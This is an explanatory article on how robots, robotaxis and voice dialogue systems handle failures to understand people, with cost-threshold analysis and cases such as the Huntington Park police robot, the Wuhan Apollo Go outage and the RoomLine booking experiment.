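# How robots and driverless cars act when they cannot understand a person

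## What it means for a machine not to understand, and what it can do next

Robots, driverless cars and telephone systems sometimes fail to work out what a person wants. Depending on its design, the machine may then continue with its task, stop, ask a question or bring in a human. On 15 June 2026, a delivery robot drove into an area that police in Chandler, Arizona, had closed off during a possible weapons incident. The robot, a small electric vehicle named Dot, belongs to the food delivery company DoorDash. Officers told it to turn back, but it kept going, according to Geo News' *Robot refuses to leave active SWAT scene in Arizona* (2026). No operator was nearby, so the police contacted DoorDash, and a technician took the robot away in a truck.

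Moritz, writing on the legal site FindLaw, quotes DoorDash as saying the robot "behaved as designed" because it stopped and waited while the officers worked. It is unclear from this whether its sensors detected their commands. A robot that never detected the shouting needs a different engineering fix from one that detected it but couldn't interpret it.

### Non-understanding and misunderstanding

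Researchers who build spoken dialogue systems (programs that converse by voice) have worked on this problem for decades, and much of their vocabulary also applies to robots. The thesis chapter *Miscommunication and error handling* distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a non-understanding, the machine finds no interpretation of what the person said or did, or none with high enough confidence to use. In a misunderstanding, the machine settles on a wrong interpretation and proceeds as if it were right. For example, if someone says "stop" to a kitchen robot, it is a non-understanding when the speech recogniser returns nothing and a misunderstanding when it returns "chop".

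A machine can detect a non-understanding at once, because its own software has produced no interpretation. Bohus and Rudnicky write in *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!* that systems know "by definition" when a non-understanding has happened, although they mostly cannot tell why. A misunderstanding leaves no such evidence, because the system has picked an interpretation and moved on, just as it does when it understands correctly. Something later has to expose the error, usually an objection from the person, and sometimes nothing does.

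A failure to understand is by definition detectable for a telephone system, which has just asked a question and is waiting for the answer. A robot crossing a pavement is not waiting for anyone to speak, so if its software never separates a shout from the traffic noise, it has no failed interpretation to detect.

When an exchange fails, speaker and listener can repair it, for example by repeating, rephrasing or asking a question. A survey of twelve languages, cited in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026), found that somebody starts a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. But repairing a misunderstanding requires the person to show that something is wrong, and with robots people often don't. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) used 240 recorded conversations in which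 a social robot explained recipes and made scripted mistakes, such as interrupting or saying something irrelevant. Users pressed a button whenever an utterance struck them as wrong. The best detection model did no better than chance on silent video of the users, and 17 human viewers classified only 56% of a sample of clips correctly. The mistakes had no consequences, so people may well react more visibly to a robot that is about to run into them.

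A speech recogniser typically gives its output a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score falls below a rejection threshold, the system discards its interpretation and treats the input as not understood. Designers can raise the threshold to let fewer wrong interpretations through, but the system then also discards more correct ones. *Miscommunication and error handling* mentions 0.3 as a possible default and gives an example in which a threshold of about 0.42 produces the fewest total errors. Minimising total errors counts a wrongly accepted command and a wrongly rejected one as equally bad, which is seldom true for a stop command.

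### Where understanding fails

Paek and Horvitz (2013), in *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty*, adapt four levels of understanding from the psychologist Herbert Clark: channel, signal, intention and conversation. When a nurse asks a hospital robot that carries linen for something, these levels roughly correspond to catching the sound, recognising the words, parsing the meaning and grasping the nurse's goal. Each level depends on the ones below it.

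- At the channel level, the nurse calls out while the trolley rattles, and the software that decides where speech begins and ends cuts off the command or passes on an empty recording.
- At the signal level, the whole sound arrives, but the recogniser turns "halt" into "hall".
- At the intention level, the recogniser gets every word of "hang on a second" right, but the robot's list of commands contains only "stop" and "halt". Bohus and Rudnicky's room-booking system had this trouble with "erase reservation", because its grammar contained only "cancel" and "delete".
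- At the conversation level, the nurse says "stop blocking the door". The robot parses a request to stop and stands still, in the doorway.

Newer robots often run on a single neural network that turns an instruction into movement without separate stages. The levels still describe what can go wrong, but an engineer can no longer inspect each stage in turn.

The right repair depends on the level at which understanding failed. Bohus and Rudnicky point out that asking the person to repeat makes sense after a door slam but is no use when the phrase is missing from the grammar. At the channel level, the machine may also clearly hear words meant for somebody else, as when a parent shouts "stop!" at a child while a robot is passing. Paek and Horvitz's prototypes used a camera to estimate whether the speaker was facing the machine, and treated clear words from someone who wasn't as probably overheard.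 That is reasonable for a receptionist program on a desk but less so near a moving vehicle, because a person telling the vehicle to stop for a child may well be looking at the child.

### Input that is not words

People often try to stop a machine without words, and the machine must first determine whether their behaviour is a signal at all. Paek and Horvitz give scratching an itch as an example of behaviour that is not a signal.

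A scream is outside a speech recogniser's vocabulary. The recogniser chooses the most probable output it can represent, so it may transcribe the scream as nothing or as a word that nobody said. Crying is ambiguous even to a human driver, because a passenger in tears may want the car to stop or may want to get home. A raised palm works only if it is in view of a camera and the software has a category for the gesture. The software must also distinguish a police officer's signal from a wave to a friend.

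A person who does not answer a machine may be busy or uninterested, or may be unable to respond. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an assistant that offered to make calendar entries from e-mail. If the user did not answer its question, LookOut waited a while and then withdrew, assuming the user was busy or not interested. If a driverless car assumed the same about a passenger who had lost consciousness, the result would be a missed request, meaning a genuine call to stop or to help that the machine does not act on.

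Robots may also fail to respond to physical force. At a Haidilao hot pot restaurant in California, a dancing humanoid robot knocked tableware about beside a group of diners. Jacobs, in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance*, recounts that one employee tried to hold it while searching a phone, apparently for the controls in the robot's app. According to HotNews.ro's *Un robot umanoid a scăpat de sub control într-un restaurant chinezesc*, three staff had to drag it away by a strap at its neck, and its legs and arms kept moving throughout. The company said that the robot was not malfunctioning, that its movements were preprogrammed, and that a guest had asked to have it closer to the table. Any human onlooker would see three people pulling at a dancer as a request to stop, but the pulling did not interrupt the robot's routine.

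### Five responses

A machine that cannot interpret an input with confidence can carry on, guess, ask, stop or hand over to a human.

Carrying on means continuing the task as though the input had not occurred, which is also the default when the designers made no provision for the input. Guessing means acting on the most probable interpretation, and it suits actions that are easy to undo. When LookOut could not determine the date of a meeting, it opened the calendar at a likely week and left the rest to the user. Guessing is less safe for a robot arm holding a pan of hot oil.

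A machine starts a repair by asking, and the simplest way to ask is to show that it registered something but could not interpret it. In *Not understanding*, a design pattern for robots, Pollmann proposes that the robot turn to face the person and give an error signal with light or sound. The signal is the same whether the robot failed to record the input or failed to extract its meaning, so the person cannot tell whether to speak louder or choose other words. Most people repeat themselves, and this often goes badly. *Miscommunication and error handling* cites a 1998 study of a dialogue system in which the chance of a recognition error was 0.16 after a correctly recognised turn and 0.44 after a misrecognised one. One reason is that people over-articulate when they repeat themselves, which many recognisers handle poorly.

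In the field of automated vehicles, the minimal risk condition is the stopped or parked state that engineers design a vehicle to reach when it cannot continue its trip. It is called "minimal" because it carries less risk than driving on, though some risk remains. A needless stop is a halt or call for help that the person did not want.

The last response involves two events, escalation and handover. Escalation is passing a problem that the machine cannot resolve to a human. Handover is when a human gains the power to decide what the machine does next. Telephone systems often escalate in fixed steps, which Bohus and Rudnicky describe: the system apologizes and repeats the question after the first failure, offers more help after the second, and transfers the caller to a human operator after the third. Handover happens as soon as the operator picks up. In Chandler, the police had to escalate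 the problem themselves, and they still had a robot in their cordon until the technician came. The human helper also has to understand the machine. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) deals with robots that ask people for help, for instance to replace a broken sensor, and points out that the request may not match what the helper knows about the robot or its surroundings.

### When stopping is the better choice

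If the machine can only stop or carry on, it can choose with a short calculation. Let p be the probability that the person is asking it to stop, F the loss from a needless stop, and M the loss from a missed request. Correct decisions have zero loss.

| | The person wants a stop | The person does not |
|---|---|---|
| The machine stops | 0 | F |
| The machine carries on | M | 0 |

On average, stopping costs (1 − p) × F and carrying on costs p × M. Stopping is better when the first figure is smaller, and rearranging gives

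p > F / (F + M).

Ling and Sheng (2008) derive the same threshold for yes-or-no classification in general in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. They use cancer diagnosis and bomb searches as examples where one kind of error is more serious than the other.

As an invented example, if a missed request does 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, the threshold is 1/100, and the machine should stop as soon as there is more than a 1% chance that the person means the request. Counting a needless stop as 1 unit of harm, at a probability of 2% stopping does 0.98 units of harm on average and carrying on does 1.98. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 50%. The low threshold causes many needless stops. When the probability is 2%, 98 of every 100 stops will be needless.

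The rule also shows how an ordinary rejection threshold can affect a stop command. Suppose a robot discards any interpretation scoring below 0.3 and carries on. If the score is a true probability, the robot will stop only if there is at least a 30% chance that someone asked it to. Its designers have in effect treated a missed request as little more than twice as bad as a needless stop, perhaps without considering the comparison. *Making grounding decisions* (Skantze, 2007) instead derives thresholds for dialogue systems from estimated costs, including the consequences of failing at the task.

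The simple rule counts only the inconvenience of a stop, but stopping often does other harm. Futurism's *Two Delivery Bots Blunder Into the Middle of a Police Incident* describes two robots in Hollywood that stopped beside emergency workers who were attending to a man in distress. One backed out after half a minute, but the other stayed less than a foot from the group until the man left on a stretcher about three minutes later. A driverless taxi that stops in traffic can endanger the passenger who asked it to stop. If stopping carries a danger S, whether or not anyone asked the machine to stop, the threshold becomes (F + S) / (F + M). With the earlier figures of 1 and 99, a danger of 49 raises the threshold from 1% to 50%. If the danger is 99 or more, the machine should never stop at that spot, however clear the request, and should drive somewhere safer first.

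Horvitz adds asking to the calculation for LookOut, which gives two thresholds instead of one. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the penalty for asking is 0.1 when the person wanted nothing and 10 when the request was genuine, because the machine keeps moving while it waits for the reply. With F at 1 and M at 99, asking is then the best choice for probabilities between about 0.1% and 8%. If the penalty for delaying a genuine request is 50, the upper limit falls to just under 2%. A fast-moving machine therefore has little use for questions, even assuming that the person answers and the machine understands the answer. Horvitz adds that the penalties change with circumstances, so a fixed threshold will be wrong some of the time.

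The threshold method relies on accurate estimates of p, and Ling and Sheng warn that some classifiers do not produce them. Rare events make this worse. When only about 1% of the examples are positive, most classifiers that aim for accuracy will tend to label everything negative, so a robot trained that way could be right 99% of the time without ever stopping for anyone. One remedy they describe is to search the training examples for the cut-off with the lowest cost, which requires only that the classifier rank the examples correctly. This helps as long as new inputs resemble the training examples. A classifier may put the chance of a genuine request at 0.5% because it has learned from thousands of similar sounds that were almost all harmless. It may also produce 0.5% for a scream unlike anything in its training data, with no evidence to support that estimate, and a machine with a 1% threshold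 would carry on in both cases.

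## Help buttons on a police robot and in stalled robotaxis

A machine with a help button doesn't have to estimate what a person means, because a press is a request for help unless it is accidental or a child is playing. Yet people who pressed such buttons in a California park in 2019 and on the roads of Wuhan in 2026 got no timely help. The police robot in the park continued its patrol, while the robotaxis in Wuhan had already stopped.

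### A patrol robot in Huntington Park

In June 2019 the police department of Huntington Park, a city just south-east of Los Angeles, began using a K5 robot in Salt Lake Park. It leased the robot from Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company that makes security robots. The K5 was about five feet tall, weighed almost 400 pounds and had the word "POLICE" on its egg-shaped body.

NBC News' *A RoboCop, a park and a fight* (2019) reports that when a fight broke out in the parking lot, a visitor, Cogo Guebara, ran to the robot and pressed its emergency alert button. She said the robot played the words "step out of the way". "It just kept ringing and ringing, and I kept pushing and pushing," she said. She crouched in front of its camera in case it needed to see her face, but that didn't work either. Rudy Espericuta, who was with her, then dialled 911. About 15 minutes later, after the fight had ended,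 a woman with a bleeding cut on her head left in an ambulance. Throughout, the robot kept to its pre-programmed route, humming a tune and pausing now and then to play a reminder to keep the park clean.

The police chief, Cosme Lozano, explained that the alert button did not yet connect to his department. Calls went to Knightscope, which alone had access to the robot's live video. The ringing suggests that the robot registered the press and placed a call, so it probably did escalate the problem. NBC News does not report whether anyone at the company answered. Anyone who did could not have sent an officer and would have had to pass the emergency on to the Huntington Park police, so better speech recognition or a better camera would have made no difference.

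"Step out of the way" was more likely an automatic warning than a sign that the robot had misread Guebara, since she was standing close to it as it followed a fixed path. If so, one part of the robot treated her as an obstacle while another was placing her call, and no rule linked the two. The robot would not need to understand a person to follow a rule that suspends the patrol whenever someone presses the button. Such a rule would have kept the camera and intercom beside her, although the call would still have gone to the wrong place.

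The AI Incident Database's title for *Incident 77* describes the robot as having "ignored" a bystander. One classification in the record lists the nature of the problem as unknown or unclear, and another, which a machine assigned, lists it as a lack of capability or robustness. An engineer who relied on the second label would check the robot's software first, but Lozano's account suggests that the problem was how the calls were routed.

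### What the park's visitors expected

Guebara had good reason to think that a robot marked "POLICE" would reach the police. In a staff report asking the city to approve the purchase, the department had written that the K5 could "differentiate between a harmless passer-by and potential criminal", according to MuckRock's *Huntington Park's new “RoboCop” stores pedestrians' faces, scans license plates*. Most visitors had probably not read that report, and the park had no sign explaining what the robot did. One woman there asked the NBC reporters whether she should still call 911.

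Lozano said he had put up no signs because he did not want to advertise features that were not yet working. But people could still see the button and the police marking, and without a sign they had nothing else to go by. A cover over the button, or a label telling people to call 911, would have been cheap and accurate.

Knightscope had a reason to leave people unsure of what its robot could do. Its executive vice president, Stacy Stephens, confirmed to NBC that this uncertainty helps deter crime, because a would-be offender may overestimate the robot. That may work on offenders, but a bystander in an emergency can make the same mistake and lose time pressing a button that doesn't reach the police. Ross Knepper, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told NBC that speech adds to the problem because even simple phrases change what people expect of a robot.

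By February 2020 the button did reach police dispatchers, according to Knightscope's *What Happened in Huntington Park?* (2020). The post also reproduces an analysis that the police gave the city council, which compares June to December 2019, when the park had the robot, with the same months of 2018, when it did not. Entries for police activity in the park fell from 277 to 249, and crime or incident reports fell from 48 to 26. The analysis describes the robot as "operating at full capacity" during the 2019 period, which is hard to reconcile with Lozano's statement that the button and the live video were not yet connected to his department.

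These figures cannot show whether the button works. The analysis mentions requests for assistance through the button but does not count them, and a call that went only to Knightscope would not appear in police records. The figures also do not isolate the robot's effect on crime, because they cover one park with no comparison site, and building work had blocked part of the path that year. According to Knightscope, the city council voted 5 to 0 in 2021 to extend the contract by two years. The police renewed it for a sixth year in 2024.

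Other customers have been less satisfied. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting* counts at least 21 deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which have ended. Knightscope bought a security guard firm in 2026 and now plans to combine its robots with human guards. A nearby guard could answer a button press in person, but the company presents the change as a business strategy and has not linked it to the events in Huntington Park.

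### Robotaxis at a standstill in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, driverless taxis from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, stopped in the roads of Wuhan, a city in central China. Police began receiving reports at around 8:57 p.m. (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). More than 100 cars stopped, according to the police investigation cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*.

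*用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), an article by 金融科技日报 on a Chinese financial news site, describes a passenger whose car stopped just after turning a corner. The screen displayed "Driving system malfunction. Staff are expected to arrive in 5 minutes," and an instruction to stay inside with the seat belt fastened. Nobody had come after ten minutes, so the passenger pressed the SOS button, and a customer service agent answered within about 20 seconds. The agent blamed a network fault, said staff were on their way, offered a refund and suggested getting out in the meantime. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away.

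This was the button's best result that night, but the agent's advice still contradicted the instruction on the screen. The advice was reasonable for a car near a street corner, but it could have been deadly for passengers on Wuhan's ring roads, which are elevated and have no traffic lights. Some cars had stopped in a middle lane with traffic passing on both sides. A traffic officer quoted in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* confirmed that the doors could be opened, but some passengers were afraid to leave and called the police.

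A passenger surnamed Lu was stuck in an Apollo Go robotaxi on Wuhan's Third Ring Road for nearly two hours while large trucks sped past. He called the in-car SOS system useless, and his video shows repeated calls to the number on the rear-seat screen being cut off automatically, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. He finally reached customer service on a public hotline. The agent promised to send a specialist, but nobody came for almost an hour, so Lu called the police. Traffic officers arrived at about 11 p.m. with an Apollo Go driver and escorted Lu off the road.

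A passenger surnamed Zhou was also stranded one evening. Her car repeatedly warned her of a problem and advised her not to open the door, then stopped on an elevated road. Someone eventually answered her calls and promised to send a specialist, who had not arrived an hour and a half later. Passing traffic police got her out, and Apollo Go charged her the full fare. Another report, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), by 凤凰网科技, the technology desk of a Chinese news portal, describes a passenger who had to call customer service more than 20 times to get through.

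The accounts conflict on one important detail. In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger named Lu Guanggu, apparently the same man, who said his car pulled off the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. Until then, it had stood in traffic. If he is right, the button eventually helped, and the car could still move on its own or by remote command.

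### What caused the stop

In a preliminary finding, the police blamed the outage on a "system failure", and no fuller official explanation has followed. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it would publish the results of its investigation. China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits that month and resumed after an industry-wide review that ended in late June. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) reported that neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause by 23 July. 金融科技日报 reported in September that Baidu's service had still not disclosed them, although its cars had been carrying passengers again in outlying districts of Wuhan since August.

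Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's central computers than suffered a driving software failure. 凤凰网科技's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days after the outage, presents a lost connection as the established cause and says it triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping on the spot, but cites no official finding. This unconfirmed theory fits the "network" explanation that passengers heard.

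### When stopping is dangerous

An industry insider quoted by 金融科技日报 defended the halt as a deliberate safety measure, saying the cars had probably encountered something unexpected and been stopped by a self-check. There is a good argument for this design, because stopping at least keeps a car whose systems may be unreliable from running anybody over. The police reported no injuries in Wuhan.

But other vehicles can hit a stationary car. Videos from that night showed some of the robotaxis with rear-end damage or being struck from behind, and the passengers on the ring roads could neither stay nor leave without risk. The previous section treated the danger of stopping, S, as a fixed number. In a traffic lane it grows with every minute that the car stays there. Let h be the danger per minute, T the number of minutes until someone moves the car or gets the passenger out safely, and D the danger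 of driving on to a safer place. If the danger at that safer place is negligible, stopping at once is the better choice only when

h × T < D.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a car stopped in its lane does an average of 1 unit of harm per minute, while driving on to the roadside does 10 units in total. If staff arrive within the promised 5 minutes, stopping does at most 5 units of harm and is the right decision. If they take two hours, it does 120 units, twelve times as much as driving on. A car's designers therefore need to know how soon help will come to judge whether an immediate stop is safe.

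T also depends on the number of stopped cars. If ten recovery crews each need half an hour per car, not counting the drive there, a single stalled car is off the road in half an hour. If 100 cars stall at once, the last passengers wait five hours. A shared fault can also keep passengers from getting through by phone when the most people need help, either because the connection fails or because too many of them call. Either cause would fit the dropped calls in Wuhan, and the published accounts do not show which it was.

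D depends on what has broken. If only the link to the central computers had failed, the cars could presumably still see the road and steer, so pulling over would have added little danger. Zhu argued that they should ideally have pulled over. If the driving software itself had failed, D might have been so large that stopping in the lane was the least bad option. Without a published cause, outsiders cannot tell whether a better option was available.

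China's regulators have moved towards Zhu's view. 凤凰网科技 reports that a draft mandatory national standard, completed on 16 June, would require an automated car to respond reasonably using its own on-board systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The rule should reduce the number of passengers stuck in a live lane, but it does not ensure that anybody answers when they press SOS.

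### A button with nobody able to act

In Huntington Park, Guebara needed an officer or an ambulance. Stopping the robot would not have helped, because its movement was not what put the injured woman at risk, and a stationary K5 would have placed the same call to Knightscope. In Wuhan, the passengers needed someone to move the car or halt the traffic around it. Some reached agents by phone, but the agents could do neither, and the specialists they promised did not come in time. When City News Service contacted customer service about the outage, the representative knew nothing of a widespread fault and asked for a vehicle number.

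Handover requires the call to reach someone who knows where the machine is and what has gone wrong, and who can either control it or send help quickly. Checking only that the button makes a phone ring would have missed the fault in Huntington Park. Testing one robotaxi on a quiet afternoon would have revealed little about a night when 100 stopped together.

A help button that fails in this way can be worse than no button, because people try it first. Guebara pressed the button, waited and crouched for the camera before her companion dialled 911, and Lu waited almost an hour for a specialist before he called the police. Both groups had a working phone and could explain where they were, but a passenger who has collapsed, or a child travelling with them, may have no way to call for help except the button.

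Apollo Go updated the risk notice in its booking app on 18 August. The notice now lists network failures and interrupted communications among the known risks, and 金融科技日报 reports that ordering a ride counts as voluntarily accepting them.

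## A telephone booking system that failed to understand one turn in six

When no human is available to take over, a machine has to repair a failed exchange by itself. The clearest measurement of how well this works comes from an experiment that Bohus and Rudnicky published in 2005. They tested RoomLine, a telephone system that booked conference rooms at Carnegie Mellon University. It could check the schedules of 13 rooms and had a vocabulary of about a thousand words. The 46 participants, mostly undergraduates and campus staff, each had 40 minutes to attempt up to ten bookings. The researchers presented the tasks as pictures so that callers would choose their own words. They collected 449 sessions containing 8,278 turns, a turn being whatever the caller said before the system replied.

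RoomLine failed to understand 17% of the turns and misunderstood another 13.5%. Callers still completed 75.1% of their tasks overall, but the 34 native speakers of North American English completed 85.2% and the 12 other participants only 44.1%. The speech recogniser's word error rate was 19.6% for the native speakers and 39.5% for the others.

### Ten ways to respond

RoomLine had ten strategies for responding to a turn it could not understand. For one group of participants, it chose among them at random, so the strategies could be compared without any of them getting more than its share of easy cases. Bohus and Rudnicky counted a recovery as successful if the system correctly understood the caller's next turn.

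| What RoomLine did | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64.4% |
| Gave full help: the state of the booking, the question and sample answers | 58.5% |
| Gave sample answers only | 56.5% |
| Repeated its question | 49.2% |
| Explained its question and gave sample answers | 48.6% |
| Asked the caller to rephrase | 48.6% |
| Repeated its question at greater length | 37.7% |
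| Mentioned only that it had not understood | 35.7% |
| Asked the caller to repeat | 33.7% |
| Stayed silent | 31.2% |

RoomLine used each strategy fewer than a hundred times, so small differences in the table mean little. The top three strategies are statistically indistinguishable, as are the bottom four.

When RoomLine moved on, it dropped the question that had failed. If it could not tell whether the caller wanted a small room or a large one, it began suggesting rooms one at a time. Bohus and Rudnicky think this worked because one error makes another more likely. The caller gets frustrated, and the system is already having trouble with what the caller is trying to say. A new question avoids the difficult phrase. Callers also often did not repeat themselves when asked to, and only 31% of their replies to such requests were repeats.

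Telephone systems usually respond to repeated failures by repeating the question, then giving help, then transferring the caller to a human operator. At the rates above, repeating the question fails 50.8% of the time and full help fails 41.5% of the time, so roughly 21% of the original failures would remain after both steps if the two attempts were independent. The real figure is probably higher because errors cluster. Some of these callers would still not reach an operator, because the system counts only consecutive non-understandings. If it misunderstands the second answer instead, it continues with a wrong interpretation and the count starts again. None of RoomLine's ten strategies transferred the caller, so the experiment did not measure how much an operator would have helped.

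### A hidden human picks the strategy

For the remaining participants, Bohus listened to the calls and chose the recovery strategy himself, a setup known as a Wizard-of-Oz study. He had one or two seconds for each decision, and the rest of the system stayed the same.

Native speakers succeeded 85.2% of the time with both his choices and random ones. Among non-native speakers, task success rose from 31.6% with random choices to 57.4% with his, which closed about half of the gap with native speakers. The sample was small, with roughly six people in each group, though each person attempted several bookings.

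Asking the caller to repeat was one of the worst strategies when RoomLine used it at random, but it recovered 53.0% of failures when Bohus chose when to use it. He used it more than any other strategy, and it was the only one whose success rate clearly changed. He could hear whether noise or an unknown phrase had caused the failure, so he could judge whether a repeat was likely to help. RoomLine did not have this information, so the result shows that a better policy exists but not whether a machine could find it.

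As a first step, Bohus and Rudnicky trained a model for each strategy to predict whether it would work, using signals such as noise level and the number of earlier failures. With only 46 to 90 examples per strategy, the models beat a simple baseline for five of the ten strategies. When Bohus's choice matched the learned policy's, 69.8% of recovery attempts succeeded, but those may have been the easier cases.

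### What each kind of error costs

Bohus and Rudnicky also estimated how much each kind of error reduces the chance of completing a booking. They fitted a logistic regression to the sessions with random strategies. Let x be the share of turns in a session that the system did not understand, and y the share that it misunderstood. Their model is

log-odds of success = 5.28 − 7.41x − 16.62y.

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A log-odds value L corresponds to a probability of success of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

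If the system does not understand 20% of the turns in a session and misunderstands 5%, the log-odds of success are 5.28 − 1.48 − 0.83 = 2.97, a probability of about 95%. If it does not understand 5% and misunderstands 20%, the log-odds are 5.28 − 0.37 − 3.32 = 1.59, a probability of about 83%. A quarter of the turns go wrong in both sessions, but the expected failure rate more than triples, from 5% to 17%, because each misunderstanding lowers the log-odds 2.24 times as much as a non-understanding (16.62 / 7.41).

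The same numbers can be used to judge RoomLine's rejection threshold. Rejecting low-confidence interpretations raised non-understandings from 10.1% to 17.2% of turns. About 40% of these rejections, or 2.9% of all turns, were false rejections, in which the system discarded a correct interpretation. The other rejections, 4.2% of all turns, would presumably have become misunderstandings. Avoiding them adds 0.042 × 16.62 = 0.70 to the log-odds, while the extra non-understandings subtract 0.071 × 7.41 = 0.53. On these estimates, the threshold was slightly better than none, and would have been as long as fewer than about 55% of the rejections were false.

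The coefficients describe a correlation between sessions, and a hard task or a bad line could cause both the errors and the failed booking. Leaving out a related factor can change the estimate a lot. In a simpler model that omits misunderstandings, success falls from 90% to 52% as non-understandings rise from 10% to 30% of turns. In the full model, with misunderstandings held at their average of 13.5%, the same rise lowers success only from about 91% to 69%. Much of the drop in the simpler model is probably due to misunderstandings in the same calls.

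### Operators who did not admit that they were lost

The success of moving on matched an earlier result in Skantze's *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies* (2003), which studied what people do when they have to work with a speech recogniser's output. Eight users tried to find their way around a simulated campus with directions from eight operators. The operators could not see where the users were or hear them, and had to read a transcript in which about 42% of the words were wrong. Both sides knew about the arrangement, and Skantze gave the operators no instructions on handling errors.

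When a transcript made no sense, the operators said so only about a third of the time. In another third of cases they continued with the directions, and in the rest they asked about the user's surroundings. For example, one user said "I pass the wooden house now", which appeared in the operator's transcript as "yes crossing address now". The operator asked whether the user could see a restaurant sign.

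Only asking a question significantly reduced the share of users' next utterances that operators failed to understand. Continuing with the directions made no difference. *Exploring non-understanding recovery*, a chapter of Skantze's thesis, suggests that a question about landmarks leads people to use words that the recogniser is set up to recognise. The chapter rules out shorter answers as the explanation, because replies to questions averaged 8.6 words, against 7.4 for those that followed an admission.

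Users reported that the operators had almost always understood them. They felt they had done less well the longer the task took and the more often an operator admitted to not understanding. How often the operators actually failed to understand had no detectable effect. Since the operators chose their own responses, they may have asked for a repeat mainly when the dialogue was already going badly. RoomLine chose its responses at random, which avoids this problem and makes its evidence for moving on more convincing.

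In *Recovering from Non-Understanding Errors in a Conversational Dialogue System* (2012), Henderson, Matheson and Oberlander applied the idea to a robot tour guide, although their 58 participants talked to a laptop. The program described exhibits in a university building and then invited questions. To produce enough failures, it discarded every third question unless it had recently failed to understand one. It then always asked some participants to repeat themselves, while with others it used a mixture of strategies, such as offering more information about the exhibit or pretending to have forgotten an interesting fact. In a sample dialogue, a visitor asks what a sculpture represents and the program instead explains how the artist cast bronze.

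Participants rated communication higher with the mixture than with requests to repeat. The paper's tests do not support its conclusion that the mixture had a benefit on all three measures. The mixture scored higher than requests to repeat on enjoyment and lack of frustration, but the difference was not statistically significant, and participants did not find the guide more intelligent or helpful. How much people enjoyed the tour was also unrelated to how well they understood what was happening when the guide failed.

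### Voice agents built on large language models

Speech recognition has improved a lot since RoomLine, at least in good conditions. The recogniser used in *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) got 4.2% of words wrong on clearly read newspaper text. On financial calls with added noise it got 17.6% wrong, close to RoomLine's figure for native speakers.

Many current voice agents use a large language model to decide how to respond to what they hear, and the model can place orders or change bookings. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, argue that these agents have largely lost the older systems' ability to track uncertainty and confirm doubtful requests. They cite a test with 278 customer-service tasks in which a text agent completed 85%, while voice agents completed 31–51% with clean audio. Between 79% and 90% of the failures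 came from the agents' behaviour.

The models often do not ask for information they missed. *Pardon?* (2026) is a test in which silence or noise replaces the words needed to answer a question. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that models can be good at answering questions and still fail to request missing information. The paper adds that an agent must also use the reply correctly. *τ-Elicitation* (2026) measured both skills with agents that had to collect exact details from a simulated caller. The caller spelled everything accurately and corrected the agents' mistakes, yet the agents succeeded in all three test environments on only 37–54% of tasks. Even when they checked a detail and confirmed that it was wrong, they fixed only 24–37% of the errors.

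Peng and colleagues have tried to automate what Bohus did by ear. They trained small detectors to distinguish words obscured by noise from words the recogniser does not know. The system asks the speaker to repeat what noise obscured, and may ask how to spell an unknown word. Three rounds of questions reduced word errors on noisy financial calls by 31%, but the "users" who answered were a language model with a clear synthetic voice. In a test on Indian-accented speech, giving the replies in the original speaker's accent raised the remaining error rate from 4.72% to 5.15%, which erased about a third of the improvement.

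Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) object in *Ask, Don't Guess* that systems like RoomLine make people repeat a whole turn when only part of it was unclear. Their program quotes the words on either side of the unclear part and asks what came between them. This reduced word errors by up to 24% in recordings of meetings and dinner parties. The method assumes the speaker can repeat the words in better acoustic conditions, which someone shouting at a robot beside a busy road cannot do.

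Latif and colleagues propose a separate layer that decides whether to act, wait, ask or stay silent. Let p be the probability that the proposed action is what an authorised user wanted, G the gain from a correct action, C the cost of a wrong one and κ the effort of answering a question. If a question always resolves the doubt, acting at once is better than asking when

p ≥ 1 − κ / (G + C).

If G is 10 and κ is 1 (both invented values), an agent should be 95% sure before taking an action with a failure penalty of 10, and 99% sure if the penalty is 90. In tests on recorded audio, the decision layer reduced the share of overheard speech that the agent acted on from 41% to 7–10%. It still served 83–85% of valid requests, assuming its questions succeeded.

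### Why moving on does not suit a plea to stop

Moving on did well in RoomLine partly because Bohus and Rudnicky counted the system as recovered if it understood the caller's next turn, even if it never understood the previous one. This hardly matters for a room booking, since a caller who wanted a large room can turn down the small ones. But by the same definition, a driverless car would recover from failing to understand "stop the car" if it asked the passenger about the air conditioning and understood the answer.

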